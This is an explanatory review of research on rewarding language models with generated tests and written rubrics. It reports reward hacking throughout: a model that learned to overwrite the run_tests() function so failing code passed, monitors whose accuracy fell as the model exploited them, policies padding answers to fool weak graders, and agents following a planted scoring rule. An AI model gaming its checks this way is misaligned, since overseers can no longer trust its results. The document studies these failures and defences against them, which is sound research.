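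CURE needs no correct programs for training, but it relies on ground-truth tests, which the researchers took from existing datasets. It uses these tests to reward the model's programs and to decide which programs count as correct when it rewards the model's own tests. Tests written by a trained model may be able to replace the ground-truth tests. Wang and colleagues used tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model to reward another model, which improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests.

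The training problems came from programming contests, which usually state exactly what a program should do. The paper warns that choosing solutions by generated tests can fail when a problem is ambiguous. In the earlier request to remove duplicates from a list, the programmer wants to drop every number that occurs more than once. Suppose every test contains a duplicate, but 70% of the tests wrongly expect the program to keep one copy. Then p_u is 0.3. A program that keeps one copy passes all the incorrect tests and none of the correct ones, so p00 is 1, p01 is 0, and μ = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Because μ is negative, adding more tests makes it more likely that this program will be chosen over a correct one.

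### Separate models with opposed goals

A model can write more targeted tests if it sees the program it is testing. But a model that writes both the program and the tests could then earn easy reward by writing tests that its program is sure to pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this self-collusion. They divide the work between two models, rewarding one when its programs pass and the other when its tests make those programs fail.

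A tester with only this goal could write tests that no correct program would pass. Code-A1 prevents this by running each test on a program known to be correct. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the system replaces it with the right one. It discards tests that don't run or that repeat another. Half of the tester's reward depends on the share of its tests that are valid, and half on how hard they are. Training became unstable when validity wasn't rewarded, and the tests became trivial without a reward for difficulty. The system also stores and reuses tests that programs have failed, which keeps the programming model from repeating old mistakes.

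In one problem, the program had to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The programming model's first solution passed all the human-written tests, although it could return the same set twice. After training, the test-writing model produced a test that exposes the mistake, using the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a target of 0. Human-written tests can also miss bugs, and a model that sees the program can catch some of them.

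The overall gains were smaller than this example might suggest. The table gives average scores on three programming benchmarks for models of three sizes.

| Model size | Before training | Human-written tests | One model writes programs and tests | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

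The experiment also didn't measure self-collusion. To prevent it, the researchers hid the programs from the single model when it wrote tests, so they didn't observe what it would do with access. When they also hid the programs from Code-A1's smallest tester, the average score fell from 56.95 to 55.00, below the single model's score. Seeing the program thus appears to matter more than using two models. Code-A1 uses separate models to make that access safe, but the experiment didn't test whether access is unsafe for a single model.

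Training two models with opposed goals also requires a way to settle their disagreements. Code-A1 does this with a correct program for every problem. The manager's summaries have no equivalent, so a tester could keep inventing stricter demands, and nothing in the system would show that they were unreasonable.

### When a model can replace the test

In December 2025, researchers tested what happens when a model can replace the function that evaluates it. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems for 200 steps, rewarding programs that passed the tests. In the prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its program, but not that the model could overwrite this function by defining another with the same name.

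Before training, the model did this in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems after training, 79% of its answers failed the real tests but passed the model's own version. In another 14%, the model solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function. Some of the replacements ran no tests at all, some printed results without checking them, and others contained wrong tests that the model's wrong solution would pass.

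The researchers compared several countermeasures, with three runs for each. A monitor flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers either penalized those answers or left them out of training. With a perfect monitor based on the real tests, penalizing flagged answers reduced hacking to about 0%, and leaving them out reduced it to 0.9%. In both cases, the model also became better at programming than one trained without the loophole.

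Realistic monitors gave mixed results. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalizing the answers it flagged prevented hacking in all three runs. When the researchers left out the flagged answers instead, the model still learned to hack in one run. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half the time. It caught most of the hacks, so penalizing the answers it flagged gave some protection, but leaving them out failed in two of three runs. With this judge, both methods also made the model worse at programming, probably because the judge flagged many honest answers.

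A model can also learn to exploit a monitor. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The researchers also tried asking the model to cheat during training and removing that request afterwards, which can keep a model from learning to cheat without being asked. This helped in some runs, but in others the model cheated almost as much as before.

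Developers can close this loophole by denying the model access to the evaluation function. That is harder when the model is supposed to write the check. A replacement that tests nothing is easy to recognize as cheating, but a weak test could result from an honest misreading of the request.

### Using labelled outputs to improve a check

Another approach is to test checks against known verdicts before relying on them. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with answers labelled right or wrong. A model reads some of them and writes several small sets of Python checks. The system then repeatedly chooses a promising set, shows the model which answers that set wrongly accepted or rejected, and has the model revise it. The search runs for 20 steps and favours small sets, and the final sets contained one to six functions.

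The first drafts of the checks were poor, even though the model had seen labelled examples. The researchers scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a check accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The first drafts scored between about 26 and 57 on GPT-4.1's answers to four benchmarks. The search improved nearly all of them, often by a wide margin. The score of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 to 85.1 for complex function calls, in which a model must use several software tools correctly.

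These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same labelled answers for the search and the scoring, and reported the best run. In a harder test, they applied the same checks to answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4's function-call checks then scored 49.7 both before and after the search, but the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's instruction-following checks rose from 25.1 to 79.5. Some checks had captured the task itself, while others apparently relied on patterns specific to GPT-4.1's answers. A check that relies on such patterns is unsafe to use as a reward, because training changes the outputs it has to score.

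Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested using the checks as rewards but did not train a model on them. They let GPT-4.1 call the checks while answering, which raised its accuracy by 17.0 points on the instruction-following benchmark and by 1.6 to 6.6 points on the others.

The labels in these experiments came from the benchmarks' own scoring programs, but a person could supply them too. If the manager marked 50 old summaries as reliable or unreliable, the labels would provide information about what the manager wants that cross-checking a model's own functions can't. With so few labels, the search might still settle on a coincidence, such as reliable summaries mentioning the warehouse more often. The search would also be limited to properties that a short program can compute, so it couldn't check whether a supplier contract explains a rise in returned jackets.

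## Training against written rubrics

A rubric can include criteria that no short program can test, such as whether a source supports a claim, because a language model does the grading. Developers can therefore train models to write medical advice, research reports and other text that has no answer key. But the grading model makes errors that code largely avoids, and rubrics don't make it easier to turn what people want into criteria.

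### From criteria to a reward

The basic reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers both:

reward = (weight of the desired features present + weight of the faults absent) ÷ total weight,

with every weight counted as a positive number. Suppose a rubric for the manager's summaries has three criteria:

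- The summary states how returns changed (5 points).
- It cites a source for every claim (3 points).
- It presents a guess as a fact (−2 points).

The original summary states the change, cites nothing and marks its guess as a guess, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. The rewritten summary states the change, cites a source for everything and presents the guess as a fact, so it scores (5 + 3 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.8. The rubric covers this fault and every verdict is correct, but the worse summary scores higher because citations are worth 3 points and marking the guess is worth only 2. A penalty of 4 points for presenting a guess as a fact would reverse the order.

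Training can magnify such a small difference. Most experiments with rubrics use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes that kind of answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the group contained only the two summaries, their advantages would be −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1.

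### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write medical rubrics and o3-mini to write scientific ones, using reference answers and listing 7 to 20 criteria per question. The criteria were supposed to reflect expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, differ in importance and make sense on their own. Some criteria are "pitfalls", worded as mistakes to avoid and worth 0.9 each.

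They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, rather than adding up the weights of individual criteria. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from learning what that judge rates highly. This less easily explains the gain on GPQA-Diamond, because its questions are multiple choice.

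A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared sources of criteria. Training on plain ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%. A judge that compared answers with the reference but had no rubric did about as well, at 31.7%. Rubrics written from the reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly more than the physicians' rubrics, at 34.8%.

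Model-written rubrics can thus be as useful for training as human-written ones if the model has good information about what an answer should contain. A complaint such as "this feels padded" contains much less of that information than a reference answer, so the result without references is probably a better guide to how useful a rubric based on a complaint would be.

### A production use

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used rubrics to train its released model Kimi K2. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes reinforcement learning that combines verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", which lets the model also learn from evaluating its own outputs. The company's announcement of the model gives research reports as an example of work that verifiable rewards usually don't cover. The company also selected training data by having a judge use rubrics to score simulated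 tasks in which agents use software tools.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the next version, which learned from text and images together. During training, judges called generative reward models assessed qualities such as helpfulness and strict adherence to instructions. The finished models' benchmark scores don't show how much these rewards contributed or whether the models learned to exploit them.

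### Exploiting the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied such exploitation directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by models other than the one being trained. For each subject, they ran the same training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges but did not influence the training.

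Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared the graders with human experts on a separate set of answers. The strong grader and the reference judges both scored about 80 out of 100 on an accuracy measure, and the weak grader scored about 75, a modest difference that had large effects in training.

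The researchers measured these effects with an exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, they found the criteria that the grader accepted now but had not accepted 25 training steps earlier. The rate is

weight of newly accepted criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly accepted criteria.

With the weak grader, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine with the weak grader, it rose about as much for two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as for the small one.

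The true rate of wrong credit may be higher, because the measure counts only criteria that all three reference judges reject. The rate can also rise without the grader making more mistakes. If the grader wrongly accepts 13 of 33 new criteria early on and 13 of 20 later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because real improvements have become rarer.

With the weak grader, the medical model's answers got worse after step 200. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by that step, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.316.

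The researchers collected 53,447 cases of wrong credit and had models describe and sort the causes. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

- The grader accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0%). For example, a criterion requires a diagnosis and the reason for it, but the answer gives only the diagnosis.
- It treats something unstated as stated (34.6%). An answer that sounds cautious might receive credit for telling the patient to see a doctor.
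- It matches too loosely (29.4%). A criterion might require a particular dose, and the grader accepts any discussion of dosage.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The grading prompt for both already included an instruction to reject any criterion the answer didn't fully meet. Writing simpler criteria may be a better way to avoid the first kind of error. Zhang and colleagues did this for RubricBench by allowing only one constraint per item.

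### A signal to stop training

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. Their "self-internalization gap" compares how the model answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

1. The model receives the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. The researchers compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives these answers with the rubric in the prompt.
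3. They compute the same average without the rubric and subtract the first figure from it.

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. Answers written with the rubric are a good target by the rubric's own standard. In medicine, they scored 0.75 out of 1 with the reference judges before training, compared with 0.25 for answers written without it.

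In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of their peak. The weak grader's scores rose until about the end of training, so they did not show that the reference judges' scores had peaked.

However, this signal can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how closely the model meets the rubric's criteria. With the strong grader, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric thought the answers had become worse.

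### Exploiting the rubric

The study's most important result for translating feedback into reward checks is that the three frontier models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubrics. They compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong grader and from the same model before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

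The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Only completeness improved.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Better grading reduces the damage but can't resolve this conflict, because the same models gave both sets of verdicts. Across the four runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one.

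Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the problem lies in what rubrics usually list. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers showed the largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

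The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. Meeting more presence criteria was associated with more false claims, but barely with a higher share of false claims. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. A manager who complains about padding could therefore get even more of it if the agent's rubric lists topics that a good summary should cover.

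Rubrics written by physicians can have the same weakness. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards the presence of content, and 22.5% rewards correctness or the absence of faults. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, completeness again rose and factual correctness fell, but the overall rating dropped only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's more balanced criteria may explain the smaller drop, although the questions also differed.

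The prompt given to the judges without rubrics favours the untrained model's shorter answers. It told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which is sensible for medical advice. No doctors or patients compared the answers, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting. They also didn't test whether giving faults more weight would solve the problem. Their results are good evidence that the rubrics left out qualities that matter, but weaker evidence that real users would prefer the untrained model.

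### Changing which criteria count

One response is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and it uses the full rubric for evaluation.

Suppose one answer beats the group average by 4 points on a single criterion, while another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. With the full rubric, both lead by 4 points. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an unproven intuition.

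The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from other datasets. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. With 50% dropout, the average score from Sonnet late in training was 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%.

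Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks changed little, so a developer who knew when to stop could get much of the benefit without dropout. In medicine, the best checkpoint from the run without dropout scored higher than the run with dropout averaged late in training. The method is most useful when a developer has no second judge to find the stopping point. Too much dropout can also hurt, since ignoring 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than ignoring none.

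Dropping criteria at random has less effect when some of them repeat. If two criteria ask for almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 75% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears half the time. This further improved the scores given by the stronger judge at every model size.

Dropout can make a grader's blind spots harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion missing from the rubric. Rotating the three checks on the manager's summaries, for example, would still not test whether a source supports the claim.

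### Asking for evidence and rewording criteria

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses both grading and the wording of the rubric. One grading error it describes is "Vacuous Credit", or giving credit for something the answer doesn't contain. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

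To measure how often AI judges give credit for missing content, researchers took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore made credit less likely, but usually didn't change the verdict. Removing one such mistaken credit can turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative.

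MetaRubric has the judge give three scores instead of one: whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 would receive 0.1. A separate small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer, which tests whether the information is there.

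Between stages of training, the system gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewords unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision must bring the judge's verdicts closer to reference verdicts on held-out answers and keep the meaning of the initial rubric. On HealthBench, the system revised 45.2% of the criteria at least once.

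Across three models, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. But the best of the newer training algorithms without MetaRubric came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it. On the hardest HealthBench questions, one of these algorithms slightly outperformed MetaRubric with Qwen3-4B. Each result comes from a single training run.

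The rewritten rubric also isn't clearly a better statement of what physicians want. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-4B on the final rubric from the start, it scored 9.04% on those HealthBench questions, barely above its 8.83% before training. Ordinary training reached 10.56% and MetaRubric 13.02%. The changes apparently helped because they matched the errors the model was making at the time.

Keeping the meaning of the initial rubric prevents the criteria from drifting towards whatever the policy already does. In HealthBench, it also preserves the criteria that physicians wrote. But if a model misread the original complaint, keeping the rubric's meaning also preserves the mistake. For example, MetaRubric could clarify how to recognize hedging in the manager's summaries, but it would have to keep the ban on hedging.

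Other systems can change how they interpret the feedback during training. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model add, delete, merge and reweight criteria. That model consults a record of earlier failures and revisions so that it can recognize a recurring problem or a change that didn't work. The model trained this way scored 36.0 on HealthBench, compared with 33.0 for the best alternative tested. Revising the criteria could correct a misreading of the user's feedback, but it could also introduce one, and the record contains models' analyses of the training rather than new comments from a user.

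### Repairing a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before the policy can exploit them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the request and then repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model writes a bad answer that is meant to pass every criterion.
2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that it has a serious defect.
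3. A repair model changes the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The grader checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the other valid criteria are still there.

In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that says Paris is in Asia gets full marks until the system adds a criterion about the location. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

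The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs for which the better answer was known. Accuracy averaged 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the initial rubrics and 74.0% with the best competing method. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The average number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from making the rubrics longer. In RubricBench, by contrast, additional rounds of refinement made almost no difference. Concrete counterexamples may be more useful than asking a model to reconsider its criteria, but the two studies also used different test pairs.

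The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 user requests. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% before training to 18.2% with the initial rubrics and 24.3% with the repaired ones. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%, so the repair added little. Because the win rates are adjusted for length, padding is unlikely to explain the gains. But the researchers didn't track wrong credit during training, and they describe their evidence that the repair reduces reward hacking as indirect.

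Of these methods, RubricArmor deals most directly with translation, because it looks for requirements that the first rubric missed. But it can find only defects that its quality judge recognizes. Given the three checks on the manager's summaries, the attacker could write a short, fully cited report that blames the supplier without evidence, and the judge might well recognize that it is unreliable. If the manager used "padded" to mean too much background, though, not too many words, a 200-word summary that is half background would pass the word limit, and the judge would have no reason to call it defective.

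Rubric Dropout, MetaRubric and RubricArmor all run without input from the person whose wishes the rubric represents. People may have written the starting criteria, but models determine the later changes. In RubricArmor, a person could replace the quality judge and look at a bad answer that had passed every criterion. The manager would probably find it easier to object to such a summary than to notice what a list of criteria was missing.

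## Experiments without training: revising work against one's own criticism

Optimization against a check doesn't require training. In the revision loops described earlier, the model's weights stay the same, but its prompt grows to include earlier drafts, scores and comments. Some systems continue from the latest draft, while others keep the one with the highest score.

Keeping the draft with the highest score favours overrated drafts as well as good ones. Suppose five drafts are equally good, and the judge's score for each is independently and equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The highest score will be a point too high unless the judge underrates all five, which has a 1 in 32 chance. On average, the winner's score is therefore about 0.94 points too high (31/32 − 1/32). Scoring the winner again would reveal this random error, but not a judge's constant preference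 for confident wording, which would affect the second score too.

Experiments on such loops are cheap because they need only ordinary access to a model. They also resemble what happens when a manager asks an agent to improve a report. But most runs are short, and researchers usually get the final score from benchmarks or other models rather than people.

### Essays that improved only for the judge

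Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had both a model and people score essays as the model revised them. They used 23 personal essays from college applications, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acting as both author and judge under different prompts. In each of five rounds, the judge wrote suggestions and gave scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality, and the author then revised the essay. Three paid annotators with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same human-written rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

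With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for conventions. Since the judge and the annotators had the same rubric, the gap is mostly evidence of grading error, although words such as "style" can be interpreted differently.

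A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the annotators'. The inflation therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a model as a judge. The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the annotators', and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

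Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly approves. With only 23 essays in each setting, the test could have missed a smaller gap. But the result is a reason to have the final draft scored by a judge that can't see the earlier rounds.

GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds, so stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Both models are now far out of date, but newer ones show a related bias in different settings. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that judges in a Meta AI study preferred AI-written sections of scientific papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to develop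 an automatic reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. These results suggest that newer judges still favour text written by models, but neither study tested whether repeated revision with a shared history makes this worse.

Revising against a self-written rubric can also improve work by outside measures. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (Deng, 2026) describes research agents that write a rubric before they start. They break a loose instruction into goals, compare these with the scientific literature and the available data, and later revise their report wherever it fails a criterion. This raised scores on one benchmark by an average of 2.08 points across three models, and on 20 tasks from another by an average of 16.8 points across three agent systems. The literature and data probably helped by supplying evidence about what a good analysis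 needs, but an agent can't look up in the literature what a particular manager means by "padded".

### Letting a model repair the rubric

A model might notice that a rubric is bad once it sees what the rubric rewards. *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) tests this by planting flaws in rubrics. The model first writes an answer using the flawed rubric and explains why that rubric would rate the answer highly. It then rewrites the rubric with the answer and explanation in its prompt, and writes a new answer using the new rubric.

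In the first experiment, five models did creative writing tasks, such as a film review that concentrates on photography. Gallego had added what looked like internal scoring code to each rubric, according to which any text containing a certain irrelevant word would get the maximum score. On average, the models used the word in 59% of their first answers, but in only 3.2% after they rewrote the rubric. Simply telling them not to exploit the rubric reduced the rate to about 42%. A judge that used the original rubrics, without the planted code, rated the final answers at least as highly as the first ones.

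In the second experiment, two coding agents worked on a modified version of the game Pokémon Red. Their instructions included a note, marked as private, that an internal benchmark measured whether every text ended with a question to the user. One agent followed the note in five of eight tasks and the other in six. Neither followed it after rewriting the instructions.

Across the two experiments, the models typically exploited the flaws in 50% to 70% of cases, and rewriting cut this by more than 90%. But these flaws were easy to recognize. A reward for an irrelevant word has nothing to do with good film reviews, so a model can reject it without knowing anything about the user. The ban on "may" in the manager's rubric is harder to recognize as a flaw because it looks like ordinary advice on clear writing. The agent would need to know that the manager's complaint was about reliability to see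 that the ban is wrong.

Rewriting doesn't provide that knowledge. Gallego describes the exploited answer as a source of information about what the user wants, but because of the information limit, that answer can only help the model use evidence it already has.

The experiments also don't test whether a model would remove an unusual requirement that the user wants. A company might have a good reason to end every message with a question. If the model treats anything odd as a flaw, its rubrics could become more conventional and less faithful to what the user wants.

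### Learning a hidden judge's taste

More feedback would give the agent new evidence, if it knew how to use it. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, tested this with an AI judge in place of a person. An agent writes instructions for poems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 uses them to write the poems. Claude Opus 4.6 then scores these against a rubric that the agent can't see. The agent has a fixed budget of scores and can change its instructions as often as it likes. At the end, it submits one set of instructions, which the researchers test on new topics. They report

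normalized score = (agent's result − result without guidance) ÷ (result with the rubric visible − result without guidance).

A score of 0 means the agent's instructions worked no better than no guidance, and 1 means they worked as well as showing the rubric.

The researchers tested four agents with five hidden rubrics, running each combination three times. Final scores generally rose with the budget. Claude Fable 5 did best with small budgets but didn't improve at the largest one and ended at about the level of Opus 4.6.

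One of Fable 5's runs illustrates such learning. It had a budget of 1,000 scores, and the hidden rubric favoured the style of the poet John Milton, the hardest of the five to learn. The table gives the lowest and highest average batch score in each phase.

| Phase | Poems scored | Batch averages |
|---|---|---|
| Trying different styles | 42 | 3.0–4.1 |
| Learning how the judge uses its scale | 42 | 3.9–4.6 |
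| Looking for features that the judge rewards | 32 | 3.7–4.4 |
| Combining promising features | 206 | 4.7–6.5 |
| Testing whether those features matter | 36 | 3.4–5.2 |
| Checking the final candidates | 120 | 5.7–6.7 |

The final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap to the score achieved by showing the rubric. This was below the best batch average of 6.67, as expected, because luck helps determine which batch scores highest.

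The agent stopped after using 478 of its 1,000 scores. Agents often left part of their budget unused, and the unused share grew with the budget. In follow-up runs, the researchers withheld the final evaluation until an agent had used 95% of its scores. The agents then used much of the remainder by rescoring existing instructions in large batches. A note saying that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible worked better. With a budget of 1,000, it raised GPT-5.5's normalized score from 0.133 to 0.412.

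These results suggest that, for an agent working for a person, choosing what to ask matters as much as asking more often. A manager won't score 478 summaries, but could choose between one with less background and one with the same background in fewer words. That choice would help show what "padded" meant, whereas a high score for a summary with both changes would leave it unclear which change mattered. The manager could also give reasons, which would often be more useful than a score.

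In other ways, the AI judge is easier to learn from than a person. It has a fixed rubric, gives partial credit for each feature and never gets tired. Its score is also the goal of the task, so the experiment can't show whether people would like the poems.

### Evaluators that change over many rounds

A rubric that suits an agent's first attempts may become less useful as the agent improves. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, studied this with agents that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and other software around a model. In each round, the model reads records of failed attempts and writes criteria for the agent's behaviour, such as whether it ran the scripts it had written. A judge then applies the criteria to each attempt without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. One measure of a criterion's usefulness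 is

D = share of failed attempts that violate it − share of successful attempts that violate it,

counting only attempts to which the criterion applies. If 60% of failed attempts and 10% of successful ones violate a criterion, D is 0.5. The system combines D with other measures, picks up to ten criteria, and changes the harness to address them. It adopts a new harness only if the success rate on separate validation tasks rises by more than 5 percentage points.

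The researchers tested the agents on new tasks in five areas, including programming, mathematics and office work. The table gives the average success rates with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Version | Success on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 44.2 |
| Harness rewritten without a rubric | 45.8 |
| Harness rewritten with a fixed rubric | 44.4 |
| Harness rewritten with a changing rubric | 53.7 |

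The fixed rubric did worse than no rubric, but the 1.4-point difference could be chance, since success rates in the researchers' repeated runs often varied by two or three points. The changing rubric's advantage is much larger. In two areas, the agent with the fixed rubric also did worse than the original agent, falling from 40.0% to 34.0% in office work and from 65.1% to 57.0% in code implementation. The validation step didn't prevent this. Office work had only 36 validation tasks, so a new harness could pass by succeeding on two more of them.

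In this system, the rubric only guides the changes. The benchmarks' own evaluators still decide whether an attempt succeeds, so the agent can't improve its results by writing easier criteria.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, set explicit conditions for changing a rubric. Their rubrics assess how agents use "skills", which are written procedures for particular kinds of work. A model proposes a small change based on some of an agent's attempts, and the system tests it on others that this model hasn't seen. Let H measure protection against harmful changes, and Q the rubric's quality, including how well it uses evidence and how compact it is. The system accepts a change only if

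change in H ≥ 0 and change in Q > ε,

where ε is a small threshold. The change must also bring a real improvement beyond making the judge more confident, and it must keep the rubric's structure intact. A proposal that gives credit for unsupported claims fails the test of H, and no proposal may delete a critical step.

On 50 test cases, these changes raised the rubrics' coverage of points in a human-made reference from 71.6% to 83.7%. Agreement with the reference on which attempts to accept rose from 82% to 96%. A model scored both measures. The ban on deleting critical steps makes sense here because the steps come from established procedures. But if a rubric were based on a misread complaint, the ban could keep the mistake in place, as MetaRubric's rule would.

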